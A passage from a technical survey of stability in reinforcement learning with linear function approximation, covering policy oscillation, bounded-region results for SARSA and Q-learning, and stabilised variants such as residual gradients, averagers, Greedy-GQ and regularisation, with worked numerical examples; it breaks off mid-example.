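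Bertsekas warns that oscillation can be very damaging. The policies in the cycle may all be bad, and there is often no way to check how they compare with the best one. Suppose the agent evaluates every policy with an error of at most δ in every state. If the policies converge, Bertsekas's bound puts the final one within 2γδ/(1 − γ) of optimal. If they don't, his bound weakens to 2γδ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 these bounds are 18δ and 180δ, and at γ = 0.99 they are 198δ and 19,800δ. He adds that experiments suggest the bounds are often pessimistic and that most of the eventual improvement comes within a few rounds.

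One explanation for the oscillation is that many approximations lack a property of exact policy iteration. In an exact method, raising some of the values that go into an update, and lowering none, never lowers any value that comes out. Least-squares fitting can break this rule. Suppose we fit a straight line to the values of states 1, 2 and 3. If the target for state 3 rises by 6 and the other targets stay the same, the fitted value rises by 5 at state 3 and by 2 at state 2, but falls by 1 at state 1. Raising the target for one state has lowered the estimate for another, which can be enough to reverse the preferred action.

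Aggregation avoids the problem by grouping states and averaging within each group, using nonnegative weights that don't depend on the policy. The averaged system is itself a small Markov decision process, so exact policy iteration converges. Young and Sutton's oscillating problem also used groups, but it weighted the states by how often the current policy visited them. With equal, fixed weights, the two shared values settle at 4/3 and 2/3 and the switching stops, but the agent is left with the worse of the two policies, going left forever and earning no reward.

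Wagner, in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, explains the switching as overshooting. In his simplest example, an agent earns a reward only by going left and then right, but it can't tell the two decision points apart. When its greedy policy is to go left, it finds the reward only by exploring right at the second point, so right looks better. Once the policy switches to right, it finds the reward only by exploring left at the first point, so left looks better again. Choosing left or right with equal probability would earn the reward in a quarter of episodes, and a gradual method would approach that mixture. A greedy update corresponds to an infinitely large step in the same direction, so it always overshoots.

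Some disappointing results have causes other than oscillation. For years, methods based on learned values scored around 5,000 points in Tetris, and at most about 20,000, while a direct search over the weights of the same features reached between 300,000 and 900,000. Bertsekas had suggested that oscillation might be connected to the poor scores, but Wagner's experiments suggested numerical instability instead.

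### Continuous policies and fixed points

Daniela Pucci de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2000 that approximate value iteration may have no fixed point, meaning no set of values that an iteration leaves unchanged. Zhang and colleagues restate this result for an iteration that sets the policy from the current values, applies one Bellman update for that policy, and fits the result using the features, with weights given by the policy's long-run visit frequencies. A fixed point may not exist if the policy can change abruptly as the values change, as an ε-greedy policy can, but at least one exists if the policy varies continuously with the values.

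An example with one adjustable number shows why continuity matters. Let *x* be the estimated advantage of action 1 over action 2. Suppose the agent estimates *x* = −1 from data collected by a policy favouring action 1, and *x* = +1 from data collected by a policy favouring action 2. With a greedy policy, the new estimate is −1 whenever the old one is positive and +1 whenever it is negative, so the two are never equal. If the policy instead shifts gradually from one action to the other as *x* changes, the new estimate varies continuously between +1 and −1, so it must equal the old one for some value of *x*.

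The usual continuous choice is a softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to its estimate divided by a temperature. At a high temperature, all actions are almost equally likely, and as the temperature approaches zero, the policy becomes greedy. At a low temperature, nearly equal estimates can produce any mixture of actions, so the agent can stay near a boundary without switching.

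As with the actor-critic methods, the mixture needn't be good. In Gopalan and Thoppe's problem, the weights would stay at (−1.07, 0.20) under a policy that almost always takes action 1 in state 1 and takes it about a tenth of the time in state 2. By direct calculation, this policy's average reward per step is −0.24, compared with 0.21 for the optimal policy with the same exploration rate. A softmax agent with a low temperature would have a fixed point close to this one. Its policy would no longer oscillate, but it would be about as bad as before.

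A fixed point may also fail to attract the weights. Zhang and colleagues recount earlier proofs that linear SARSA converges to one point even though its policy changes at every step. These proofs require the policy to respond weakly enough to changes in the weights, which for a softmax policy means a high temperature. If the weights are also confined to a ball, as one of the proofs requires, the differences between the value estimates stay small relative to the temperature. The agent then chooses actions almost uniformly at random and hardly uses what it has learned.

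### Gordon's bounded region for SARSA

Gordon proved in 2000 that the weights of linear SARSA(0), the one-step form of SARSA, end up in a bounded region with probability 1. The theorem also covers V(0), a related method that learns the values of states. A version of V(0) was used to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon, but the proof doesn't apply to TD-Gammon because its approximator was a neural network.

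In the proof, the average update in each episode pulls the weights towards the landmark of that episode's policy. There are finitely many ε-greedy policies, so some sphere surrounds all their landmarks. Weights just outside the sphere might still move outwards, because a landmark can attract them along a curved path. But the inward part of the average update grows with the square of the distance from the landmark, while the part that might point outwards grows only in proportion to the distance. Far enough out, every policy's average update therefore points inwards, so the weights move inwards on average however often the agent switches policies.

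Gordon's theorem requires the policy to stay fixed throughout each episode. The weights can safely change within an episode, because small steps affect later updates in that episode only slightly. But if the policy changed with them, even a tiny change in the weights could reverse a choice between two actions and alter the rest of the episode. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual form of SARSA, which uses its latest weights to choose every action.

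The proof doesn't extend to Q-learning because Q-learning's average update for a fixed policy may not pull towards any landmark. But the argument about distances still works when the matrices are positive definite. For Gopalan and Thoppe's first problem, it gives a disc of radius about 9.5 around the origin, although all four landmarks lie within 1.4 of the origin. Every greedy region is a cone that starts at the origin, so the disc overlaps all four regions and doesn't rule out any of the policies.

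Gordon warns that his bound is too loose to be much use as a practical guarantee and gives little reason to expect useful value estimates. He sees it mainly as a first step. He says that in practice only a few policies may ever be greedy after initial exploration, and that applying the same argument to those few could give a much smaller region.

### The size of the region and the speed of approach

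Zhang and colleagues analyse SARSA when the policy changes at every step, a case Gordon's theorem doesn't cover. They add a projection that moves the weights back to the surface of a large ball whenever an update takes them outside it. They also require the policy to change smoothly with the weights, though the change may be steep. If the rewards are small enough relative to that steepness, the expected distance from the weights to a particular point *w∗* is eventually at most a fixed radius plus a remainder that shrinks over time. With suitable step sizes, the remainder after *t* steps is of order log *t* divided by the square root of *t*.

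The radius is proportional to a constant *L*, which combines the steepness of the policy with the size of the rewards. When *L* is small enough, the weights end up in a small part of the ball. Linear Q-learning has no comparable guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that its weights would grow without limit on Baird's star without a projection, so with one they could keep moving through every part of the ball.

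However, the region is small only relative to the ball. Its radius grows roughly in proportion to the ball's, so choosing a very large ball to avoid interfering with learning produces a very large region. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their theorem does not establish how well the resulting policies perform. Even in the tabular case, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a region, not a point.

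Zhang and colleagues illustrated the theorem on the problem that Gordon used in 1996 to demonstrate chattering. The agent chooses between going up, which later gives a reward of −2, and going down, which later gives −1. It keeps separate values for the two choices, but one shared value for the step that follows. With a constant step size of 0.01 and a softmax temperature of 0.01, the value of going up rose and fell throughout the run. The chattering disappeared when they multiplied all the rewards by 0.1. When they multiplied them by 4, the weights chattered but stayed bounded, even though the theorem's condition probably no longer held. They plotted single runs because averaging several would have hidden the peaks and troughs.

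Shrinking the rewards has the same effect on the policy as raising the temperature. If all rewards and estimates are a tenth as large, a softmax policy at temperature 0.01 behaves exactly as it would at temperature 0.1 with the original rewards. The experiment therefore also shows that a smoother policy can stop the switching.

No one has settled whether the weights themselves keep moving in Gordon's problem when the step sizes decay. Zhang and colleagues, citing Gordon, write that decaying step sizes slow the chattering but never remove it. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that the weights do converge. In this problem the landmarks of both regions lie exactly on the boundary between them, because both choices lead to the same shared value. Gopalan and Thoppe expect all three values to converge to one number, which can differ between runs and lies between the value of mostly going up and the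 value of mostly going down. They add that the policy could still oscillate. If they are right, the agent could keep choosing the path with twice the penalty long after its weights had stopped changing noticeably.

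## When unmodified Q-learning stays bounded

Gordon's bounded-region result applies to SARSA but not to Q-learning, whose weights can diverge under some behaviour policies. Several theorems give conditions under which the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning do not diverge. Some guarantee only that the weights stay bounded, so the greedy policy may still switch forever. Others guarantee that the weights converge, though possibly to a bad policy.

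### Conditions on a fixed behaviour policy

When a fixed behaviour policy produces the data, the current state and the next state have the same long-run distribution. For TD(0), this is enough for stability. In Q-learning, however, the target uses the highest-valued next action instead of the one the behaviour policy would take, so the targets may be larger on average than the predictions. Suppose all rewards are zero. If the steps are small, the average update shortens the weight vector *w* whenever

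γ² E[(max_b φ(s, b) · w)²] < E[(φ(s, a) · w)²]

where E is the long-run average over the states and actions in the data. The left side is the mean square of the discounted highest values, and the right side is the mean square of the predictions. Rewards add a push that grows only in proportion to the length of *w*, while the inward pull grows with its square. If the inequality holds for every nonzero *w*, the pull therefore wins far from the origin.

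Convergence to one point requires more, because any two weight vectors have to move closer together. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro published a condition for this in 2008. Liu, Xie and Zhang restate it in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*:

Σ − γ²Σ∗(w) is positive definite for every w

Here Σ is the average of φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ in the data, and Σ∗(w) is the same average with each action replaced by the greedy action for *w*. A later condition, due to Chen, Zhang, Doan, Maguluri and Clarke, is

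γ² E[max_b (φ(s, b) · w)²] < E[(φ(s, a) · w)²] for every nonzero w

This condition squares the values before taking their maximum, so a large negative value counts as much as a large positive one. It implies the 2008 condition. With one action per state and linearly independent features, both conditions hold at every γ below 1, as in the theorem for on-policy TD(0).

The later condition holds in any environment, with any linearly independent features, if γ² is below the lowest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action. This rule is easy to check, and it follows from the fact that the largest of several squares is at most their sum. For a uniformly random policy, the rule requires γ to be below 0.71 with two actions and below 0.5 with four.

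For a table, this rule is necessary as well as sufficient for the condition, as can be seen by letting a single entry of *w* be nonzero. So with two or more actions, no behaviour policy can satisfy the condition once γ reaches 0.71, although tabular Q-learning converges at every γ below 1. The Q-learning version of Baird's star has features that can represent any table, and its behaviour policy takes the solid action with probability 1/6, so the condition holds there only for γ below 0.41. The values, however, grow without limit only when γ is above about 0.992.

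At discount factors near 1, a user would have to check the inequality directly. This requires knowing the long-run frequency of every state and comparing Σ with one matrix for each deterministic policy. With 20 states and two actions, there are more than a million such policies. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, call the known convergence conditions for fixed behaviour policies very difficult to verify. According to Liu, Xie and Zhang, the behaviour policy typically has to be close to the optimal one in a certain sense. But the inequalities must hold for all weights, and a behaviour policy close to the greedy policy for some weights may be far from the greedy policy for others.

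### Problems with no solution, or two

Q-learning can settle only at weights where the average update is zero. These weights are the solutions of the projected Bellman equation. Mehta and Meyn show that under a fixed behaviour policy, this equation may have no solution or several, even when there is only one weight.

A one-state problem shows how this happens. Two actions have features 1 and 3, so their estimated values are *w* and 3*w*. Both lead back to the same state and earn the same reward, and γ is 0.9. The fixed policy takes the second action a tenth of the time. The ε-greedy policy takes the currently preferred action 95% of the time. Direct calculation gives the average update, before multiplication by the step size:

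| Reward per step | Behaviour policy | Update if w ≥ 0 | Update if w < 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 1.2 + 1.44w | 1.2 − 0.72w | No solution; *w* grows forever |
| −1 | Fixed | −1.2 + 1.44w | −1.2 − 0.72w | Solutions at −1.67 and 0.83 |
| 1 | ε-greedy | 2.9 − 0.77w | 1.1 − 0.41w | One solution, at 3.77 |
| −1 | ε-greedy | −2.9 − 0.77w | −1.1 − 0.41w | One solution, at −2.68 |

In the second row, the updates push *w* away from 0.83. A run that starts below that point settles at −1.67, and one that starts above it diverges. When *w* is positive, the targets use the value 3*w*, but the fixed policy mostly updates the action whose value is *w*, as in the two-state example of divergence. An agent that follows its own estimates takes the second action most of the time, and those updates keep 3*w* from growing without bound.

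### A behaviour policy that follows the weights

Sean Meyn turned this feedback into a general result in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). His behaviour policy mixes a softmax with uniform exploration. In the version that Liu, Xie and Zhang use, the probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is

ε/n + (1 − ε) exp(κ φ(s, a) · w) / Σ_b exp(κ φ(s, b) · w)

where *n* is the number of actions. The factor κ is the inverse of the softmax temperature. It equals a constant κ₀ while the length of *w* is below 1, and κ₀ divided by that length otherwise.

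An ordinary softmax policy becomes greedier as the values grow. In this version, doubling a long weight vector halves κ, so the policy stays the same. As the weights grow, a change of fixed size therefore affects the policy less, and the average update varies continuously with the weights. An ε-greedy policy changes discontinuously, so the proofs don't cover it.

As Mehta and Meyn summarise the result, a suitable choice of ε and κ₀ guarantees that, with probability 1, the weights eventually stay within a fixed distance of the origin, wherever they start. The projected Bellman equation also has at least one solution. These conclusions are connected because the average update points inwards far from the origin, and a continuous vector field that points inwards everywhere on the surface of a ball must be zero somewhere inside it. De Farias and Van Roy's existence result for continuous policies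 uses the behaviour policy's next action in the target, whereas Meyn's keeps the maximum over actions.

The policy has to be nearly greedy, but only with respect to the current weights, which is much easier than satisfying the earlier conditions with one fixed policy. If the agent takes the greedy action with probability at least 1 − ε, the mean square of its predictions is at least 1 − ε times that of the highest values. The first inequality in this section then holds whenever ε is below 1 − γ², which is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. This calculation leaves out the extra randomness of the softmax. The lemma in the published proof is stricter:

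ε < (1 − γ)² / [(1 − γ)² + γ²]

The limit is about 0.012 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. A user can check this from γ alone, but κ₀ is harder to check because the required value depends on how evenly the policy's data cover the directions of the feature space, which depends on the environment. For a table with one state and two actions at γ = 0.99, the lemma's formula requires κ₀ to exceed about 9 million, whatever ε is. A policy with κ₀ that large is practically greedy except when two values are almost tied.

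These limits are conservative, but some limit on ε is necessary. At γ = 0.99, the single weight in Lu and colleagues' two-state example of delusional bias grows on average when it is positive and the policy takes the non-greedy action at least 5% of the time in both states. With two actions, ε = 0.1 is enough to reach that rate, and the adaptive softmax doesn't help because it only adds randomness. Under a purely ε-greedy policy, growth starts at an ε of about 0.097, nearly a thousand times the lemma's limit.

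### The 2025 theorem and its test on the star

Liu, Xie and Zhang use Meyn's policy and add a rate. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a uniformly random policy that can reach every state from every other without a fixed period. The step size at step *t* is α/(t + t₀) raised to a power above 0.5 and at most 1, up to a constant factor. If ε is small enough and κ₀ and t₀ are large enough, then after some initial period

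E‖w_t‖² ≤ (a shrinking factor) × ‖w₀‖² + B

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and *B* is a constant. The influence of the starting weights fades, and what remains is a bounded set. With a power of 1, the shrinking factor falls like a power of *t*. With a smaller power, it falls faster. The method needs no target network, no regularisation and no projection.

The set can be very large. *B* is roughly proportional to 1/β², where β measures the strength of the inward pull and is less than 1 − γ times the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ under the agent's policy. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1 − γ alone makes *B* 10,000 times larger. The formula for *B* gives a nonzero value even when all rewards, and therefore all correct values, are zero.

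For a table, the same approach gives a much better result: with an ordinary softmax plus exploration, the expected squared error goes to zero.

The theorem is consistent with Baird's counterexample, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. It covers only agents whose behaviour policy depends on their estimates, and Baird's behaviour policy is fixed.

Liu, Xie and Zhang also ran the unmodified update on a problem they call Baird's counterexample, with seven states, two actions and no rewards. They set γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, κ₀ = 100 and a constant step size of 0.1. In all 10 runs, the weights stayed bounded for the 1,500 steps plotted.

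The test provides little evidence about the theorem. Its ε is about a thousand times the lemma's limit, and its step size doesn't shrink. The environment also differs from Baird's, because every action leads to state 7. Unless something restarts the agent elsewhere, it stays in state 7 from the second step onwards, whatever its policy. If the two actions have separate weights there, as in the usual star, even a fixed random policy would keep the weights bounded at this step size. In a second comparison, with κ₀ = 10, versions with a target network, a projection or regularisation stayed bounded too.

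### Bounded on average and bounded in every run

A bound on the expected squared length doesn't by itself rule out larger and larger excursions within a single run. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives an example. A quantity decays slowly towards zero, but at step *n* it jumps by n^(1/4) with probability 1/*n*. The jumps become rarer as they become larger, and the expected value never exceeds 1. Yet the probabilities 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have an infinite sum, so the jumps never stop. A typical run has about 10 jumps in the first 10,000 steps, and a jump at step 10,000 has size 10. With probability 1, the quantity eventually exceeds every bound.

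Linear Q-learning can't jump like this once the steps are small, because each update changes the weights by at most a constant times the step size, multiplied by one plus the weights' current length. Liu and colleagues prove that, under such a growth limit, a process that drifts inwards on average approaches a bounded set with probability 1. For linear Q-learning, they also prove a rate at which individual runs approach the set and bound the probability of large deviations.

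The sequel makes a more cautious claim than the first paper's title. It says that linear Q-learning can diverge in general but stays bounded with a proper choice of behaviour policy and step sizes. Liu and colleagues add that boundedness is usually the best one can hope for without strong assumptions about the problem.

### Instability that a smaller step cures

Some runs diverge only because the steps are too large. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe a problem with one state, one action, no reward and γ = 0.9, in which the single feature is 10. The prediction is 10*w*, the target is 9*w*, and the update is

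w ← w + α(9w − 10w) × 10 = (1 − 10α)w

With α = 0.5, every update multiplies the weight by −4. The update moves the weight in the right direction but overshoots zero and lands four times as far away on the other side. Any positive step size below 0.2 stops this growth, but no positive step size stops the growth in the two-state example of divergence. So if a weight changes sign at every step, a smaller step size may help, while steady growth probably needs a different remedy.

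The overshoot comes from the size of the feature, not from bootstrapping. With a fixed target of zero, the multiplier would be 1 − 100α, and the step size would still have to be below 0.02. Multiplying all the features by 10 has the same effect on the values as multiplying the step size by 100.

Lee and Lim use a second example to show that Q-learning can converge where projected value iteration, a form of fitted value iteration, diverges. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 2 and have the values *w* and −10*w*. Again γ is 0.9 and there are no rewards. State 1 accounts for 99% of the data. Each complete fit multiplies *w* by about −4.03, so projected value iteration diverges. Linear Q-learning multiplies *w* by 1 − 10α whichever state it updates, so with α = 0.1 it reaches the correct weight in one step.

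Here small steps converge and complete fits diverge, the reverse of Baird's star. A complete fit overshoots the solution, while a partial step can stop at it. Testing one method therefore doesn't establish that the other is stable, even though both have the same solutions. A target network can also cause divergence if the program fits the weights completely between refreshes.

### A condition for convergence under a fixed sampling distribution

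Lee and Lim derive a condition that covers step size, features and changing greedy policies together. For each deterministic policy π, they define the matrix

A_π = I − α E[φ(s, a) (φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π(s′)))ᵀ]

where *I* is the identity matrix and the average is over a fixed sampling distribution that includes every state and action. If the target always used π, this matrix would multiply the distance from the solution at every average update.

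The real target takes a maximum over actions, so π depends on the weights. But when the weights change, the highest value at a state changes by an amount between the smallest and largest changes in the action values there. The effect of the maximum is therefore always a weighted average of the effects of fixed policies. Each average update multiplies the difference between the weights and the solution by a weighted average of the matrices A_π, in proportions that may change at every step.

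It isn't enough for each matrix to be stable by itself. Suppose one matrix has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and another has the rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Applying either one repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero, but alternating between them makes some vectors grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps.

The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the fastest growth rate per step that any sequence of them can produce in the long run. The condition is

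joint spectral radius of all the A_π < 1

If the condition holds, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and the average update converges to it geometrically from any starting point. If the condition holds at one step size, it also holds at every smaller one. With independent random samples and a small constant step size α, the expected distance from the solution falls to at most order √α.

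This condition covers more cases than the conditions on the behaviour policy. Tabular Q-learning with step sizes below 1 satisfies it at every γ below 1, because each A_π then shrinks the largest error. The one-state problem with features 1 and 3 fails it at every step size under the fixed policy, because one of its multipliers is 1 + 1.44α, which exceeds 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In another one-state example by Lee and Lim, the features are 1 and −2, and both γ and α are 0.9. The average update multiplies a positive weight by 0.397 and a negative one by −1.304. The joint spectral radius is 1.304 because it covers arbitrary sequences of multipliers, including one that repeats −1.304 forever. In actual learning, −1.304 applies at most once, because it makes the weight positive and multiplying by 0.397 keeps it positive. A step size below 0.78 would satisfy the condition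 here.

Checking this condition requires the transition probabilities, the sampling frequencies and one matrix for every deterministic policy. Lee and Lim check it for a problem with three states and two actions, and find that none of the eight matrices can stretch any vector. Someone who knows a small environment that well could compute the optimal policy directly, so the condition is more useful for understanding the algorithm than for proving that it stays bounded in an application.

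### Convergence to a bad policy

Q-learning can end with the wrong policy even on a problem that meets all these convergence conditions. Suppose there is one state and γ is 0.5. Action 1 has feature 1 and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has feature 1.1 and gives no reward. Both actions lead back to the same state, and the behaviour policy picks them equally often. For small step sizes, direct calculation shows that this problem satisfies Chen et al.'s condition, and therefore the 2008 condition, as well as the joint spectral radius condition.

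The weight converges to about 0.95. The estimates are then 0.95 for action 1 and 1.04 for action 2, so the greedy policy takes action 2 forever and gets no reward. Any negative weight would give the better policy, which collects a discounted reward of 2. With nearly greedy behaviour (ε = 0.1), the weight settles at about 0.08, and the agent still prefers action 2.

Better features remove this failure, but they don't guarantee convergence to the right values. Mehta and Meyn construct a problem with two weights in which the features can represent Q∗ exactly, yet the projected Bellman equation has two solutions when the agent behaves greedily. Both remain solutions under Meyn's policy when ε is small enough and κ₀ large enough, which is when his theorem bounds the weights. In a simulation with κ₀ = 20 and ε = 0.001, ten runs started from the same weights. Nine approached one solution and the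 tenth approached the other.

In Gopalan and Thoppe's first problem, the agent can still get stuck on always taking action 2 when it acts nearly greedily. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01, which is below the published lemma's limit for γ = 0.9, moves the landmark of that policy to about (−0.14, −1.68) by direct calculation. The landmark remains inside its own region, so the agent can still settle there.

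Computational complexity is another reason not to expect a general guarantee of a good policy. Liu, Xie and Zhang cite a 2023 result by Kane and colleagues that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when the given features can represent Q∗ exactly. No fast algorithm, however stable its weights, can find the optimal policy for all such problems unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

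## Changed algorithms that converge, and what they give up

A suitable behaviour policy can keep unmodified Q-learning bounded, but this doesn't help a program that must learn from data collected by others. Several families of algorithms change the update instead and provably avoid divergence. Depending on the family, they learn more slowly, restrict the choice of features, reach a different solution or need a simulator.

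### Residual algorithms

Q-learning ignores part of the gradient of its error, and Baird's remedy was to restore it. Let δ be the error for one transition, where *b* is the best next action:

δ = r + γ w · φ(s′, b) − w · φ(s, a)

Descending the full gradient of δ² gives the residual gradient update:

w ← w + α δ [φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, b)]

If transitions are deterministic, small steps of this kind reduce a fixed quantity, the mean squared error between predictions and targets. In the two-state example of divergence, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, updating state 1 now multiplies the weight by 0.936 instead of 1.08.

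The residual gradient method learns slowly. State 2 leads to itself, so changing its prediction moves its target almost as far, and the two parts of the gradient nearly cancel. Each update of state 2 multiplies the weight by 0.96 under Q-learning and by 0.996 under the residual gradient method. Near the solution, the residual gradient method is slower by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here and 100 at γ = 0.99. The same cancellation occurs whenever successive states have similar features.

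Baird therefore proposed a compromise, with a mixing weight *m* between 0 and 1:

w ← w + α δ [φ(s, a) − mγφ(s′, b)]

The update is Q-learning when *m* is 0 and the residual gradient update when *m* is 1. Baird reported that his star problem was solvable only when *m* was above about 0.10, and that values between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best.

These numbers don't carry over to other problems. For small steps, equal updates and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.058 for the six-state star and 0.105 for the seven-state version, by direct calculation. In the two-state example, with equal updates and γ = 0.9, it is 0.37, so the weight would still grow with *m* = 0.3. Baird also proposed adjusting *m* during learning by estimating the two average updates and choosing a mixture that doesn't increase the mean squared error.

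Random transitions cause a further difficulty for the residual gradient update. In a standard textbook example, state A leads to B or C with equal probability. Leaving B earns 1, leaving C earns nothing, and the episode then ends. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0, but a table trained by the update converges to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The update minimises the squared error of individual transitions, and part of that error comes from whether A happens to lead to B or C. Moving the values of B and C closer together reduces that part.

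To minimise the square of the average error instead, the program has to multiply an average error by an average gradient. It can estimate this product correctly by drawing two independent next states, using one for the error and the other for the gradient. A simulator can supply the second draw, but an agent acting in the world gets only one next state per action, and in a large problem it may never return to the same state. Gordon, in *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as the reason gradient descent is not a dependable solution for large random problems.

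### Averagers

Gordon's own approach keeps the Q-learning target but restricts the approximator to averagers. Each fitted value of an averager is an average of the targets, with nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1 and don't depend on the targets. If two sets of targets differ by at most *d* everywhere, their fitted values also differ by at most *d*. The least-squares fit in the two-state example lacked this property, and it enlarged the largest error by more than the Bellman update had reduced it. With an averager, the Bellman update and fit together multiply the largest difference by at most γ, just as the update does with a table.

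Least-squares fits often involve negative weights. In the straight-line fit to three states described earlier, the negative weights can enlarge the largest difference by a factor of up to 4/3, so the guarantee holds only for γ below 3/4.

The simplest averager groups states and gives each group one value. Interpolation between stored points and smoothing over neighbours can also be averagers. No averager can extrapolate. If the targets at states 1 and 2 are 0 and 6, a straight line predicts 12 at state 3, but an averager can't predict more than 6. So an averager needs stored values throughout the space, and a grid with ten intervals for each of six measurements has a million cells.

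The fixed point is a good approximation if averaging changes the true values, Q∗, only a little. If averaging changes no entry of Q∗ by more than *e*, then by the contraction property the learned values are within *e*/(1 − γ) of Q∗. When every value is within *h* of Q∗, the greedy policy is within 2*h*/(1 − γ) of optimal. Substituting *h* = *e*/(1 − γ) bounds the loss from acting greedily by 2*e*/(1 − γ)², which is 200*e* at γ = 0.9 and 20,000*e* at γ = 0.99.

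For a program that learns from experience, Gordon also requires that averaging twice give the same result as averaging once, as it does when the program groups states. With a fixed exploration policy and suitable step sizes, the values then converge with probability 1. If the policy follows the current estimates, the values can oscillate forever, as they do on a two-path problem like the one in his report on chattering. (Gordon calls this algorithm SARSA, but its target uses the next action that looks best, as Q-learning does.) The oscillation stays within a region around Q∗ whose size depends on how well the approximator can represent Q∗ and how often the agent tries its least-used action.

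*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends this idea to continuous states and actions and to infinitely many weights. It separates two operations, reconstruction and compression. Reconstruction computes each value as a weighted sum of coefficients, using nonnegative features that add up to at most 1. Compression computes each coefficient as a weighted average of values, with weights based on the behaviour policy's long-run frequencies. Neither operation can increase the largest difference between two sets of values or coefficients, so applying reconstruction, a Bellman update and compression in turn multiplies that difference by at most γ.

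With a finite list of coefficients θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the simpler of his two learning rules is:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α kᵢ(s, a) [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − θᵢ]

The number kᵢ(s, a), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a state and action affect coefficient *i*. Wang's rule subtracts the coefficient itself inside the brackets, where linear Q-learning would subtract the full prediction Q(s, a), so each update moves the coefficient part of the way to the target. With rewards between −1 and 1 and small enough steps, every coefficient stays between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ).

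Averaging the targets can stabilise the two-state example without changing which value functions can be represented. Writing the values as θ/2 and θ gives the same functions as *w* and 2*w*. Both targets are then γθ, and so is any average of them. At γ = 0.9, each round of averaging multiplies θ by 0.9, whereas a least-squares fit multiplies it by 1.08.

A stable algorithm can converge to inaccurate values even when the features can represent Q∗ exactly. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of −0.8 and state 2 gives 0.2. The true values are then 1 and 2, which the approximator produces at θ = 2. If compression weights the two states equally, the fixed point is θ = −3, and the values are −1.5 and −3. Compressing the true values gives 1.5 instead of 2 at state 2, and the long horizon multiplies this error of 0.5 by ten, to 5. Compressing from state 2 alone would give the correct values. The designer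 therefore has to choose both features and an averaging rule that suit the problem.

Wang's analysis requires only one long run of data, but the behaviour policy must be fixed and explore thoroughly. The leading error after *n* steps is roughly proportional to 1/√n. This error depends on the number of substantially different coefficients rather than the total number. One application trains the output weights of a neural network while the rest stays frozen. The theory doesn't cover a network that learns its own features at the same time.

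### Gradient methods with a second set of weights

Hamid Maei, Csaba Szepesvári and colleagues introduced Greedy-GQ in 2010, in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*. Greedy-GQ follows a true gradient, as Baird's method does, but needs only one next state per update and works with any linear features.

Q-learning can rest only where the average of δφ(s, a) is zero. Greedy-GQ measures how far this average is from zero and tries to reduce the distance:

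J(w) = E[δφ]ᵀ (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[δφ]

This is the projected Bellman error. Its gradient contains a product of averages, the same obstacle that forced Baird to use two samples. Greedy-GQ avoids it by storing a running estimate of one factor in a second set of weights, *u*:

u ← u + β [δ − u · φ(s, a)] φ(s, a)

w ← w + α [δ φ(s, a) − γ (u · φ(s, a)) φ(s′, b)]

The first line is ordinary regression, in which *u* is trained to predict the error δ from the features. The second line is the Q-learning update plus a correction for the movement of the target. The standard analysis makes α much smaller than β, so that *u* adjusts fast enough to track changes in *w*.

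In the two-state example with equal updates and γ = 0.9, *u* settles at 0.08*w*. The Q-learning part of the update then changes *w* by 0.2α*w* on average, and the correction changes it by −0.216α*w*, for a total of −0.016α*w*. The weight therefore shrinks, but with α = 0.1 it takes about 430 updates to halve. A residual gradient update would halve it in about 20. Near γ = 5/6, Greedy-GQ would barely change the weight, because at γ = 5/6 the average Q-learning update is zero for every weight.

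The maximum in the target makes J nonconvex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor point. In the earlier one-state problem with features 1 and 3, a fixed policy takes the second action a tenth of the time. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, Q-learning has no solution and its weight grows without bound. J has its minimum at *w* = 0, so Greedy-GQ converges there and estimates both action values as 0, although the true value of each is 10.

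A reward of −1 gives two solutions, at weights of −1.67 and 0.83. Q-learning moves away from 0.83, but Greedy-GQ can converge to either solution because J is zero at both. A Greedy-GQ run that starts with a positive weight settles at 0.83, where the predicted returns are positive even though every reward is −1.

Chen and colleagues point out that the known finite-time results for Greedy-GQ bound the size of the gradient, not the distance from Q∗. A small gradient means the method has nearly stopped, which can happen in both of the bad outcomes above.

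### Regularisation

A more direct way to prevent growth is to pull the weights towards zero. Lim and colleagues do this with a penalty proportional to the current prediction:

w ← w + α [δ − η w · φ(s, a)] φ(s, a)

The number η sets the strength of the penalty. (Their formula for the sampled update has a plus sign before the penalty, but their averaged equations have the minus sign that the proof needs.)

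An example from Chen and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback. It has two states, two actions and a single weight *w*. Action 1 always leads to state 1, and action 2 to state 2. Actions 1 and 2 earn rewards of 1 and 2 in state 1, and 2 and 4 in state 2. The features equal the rewards, so the estimates are *w*, 2*w*, 2*w* and 4*w*. The behaviour policy picks both actions equally often.

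At γ = 0.9, the true values are 35.2, 38, 36.2 and 40, and the best fit to them is *w* = 13.7. For positive weights, the average regularised update is proportional to 1 + (0.08 − η)*w*. Direct calculation gives these results:

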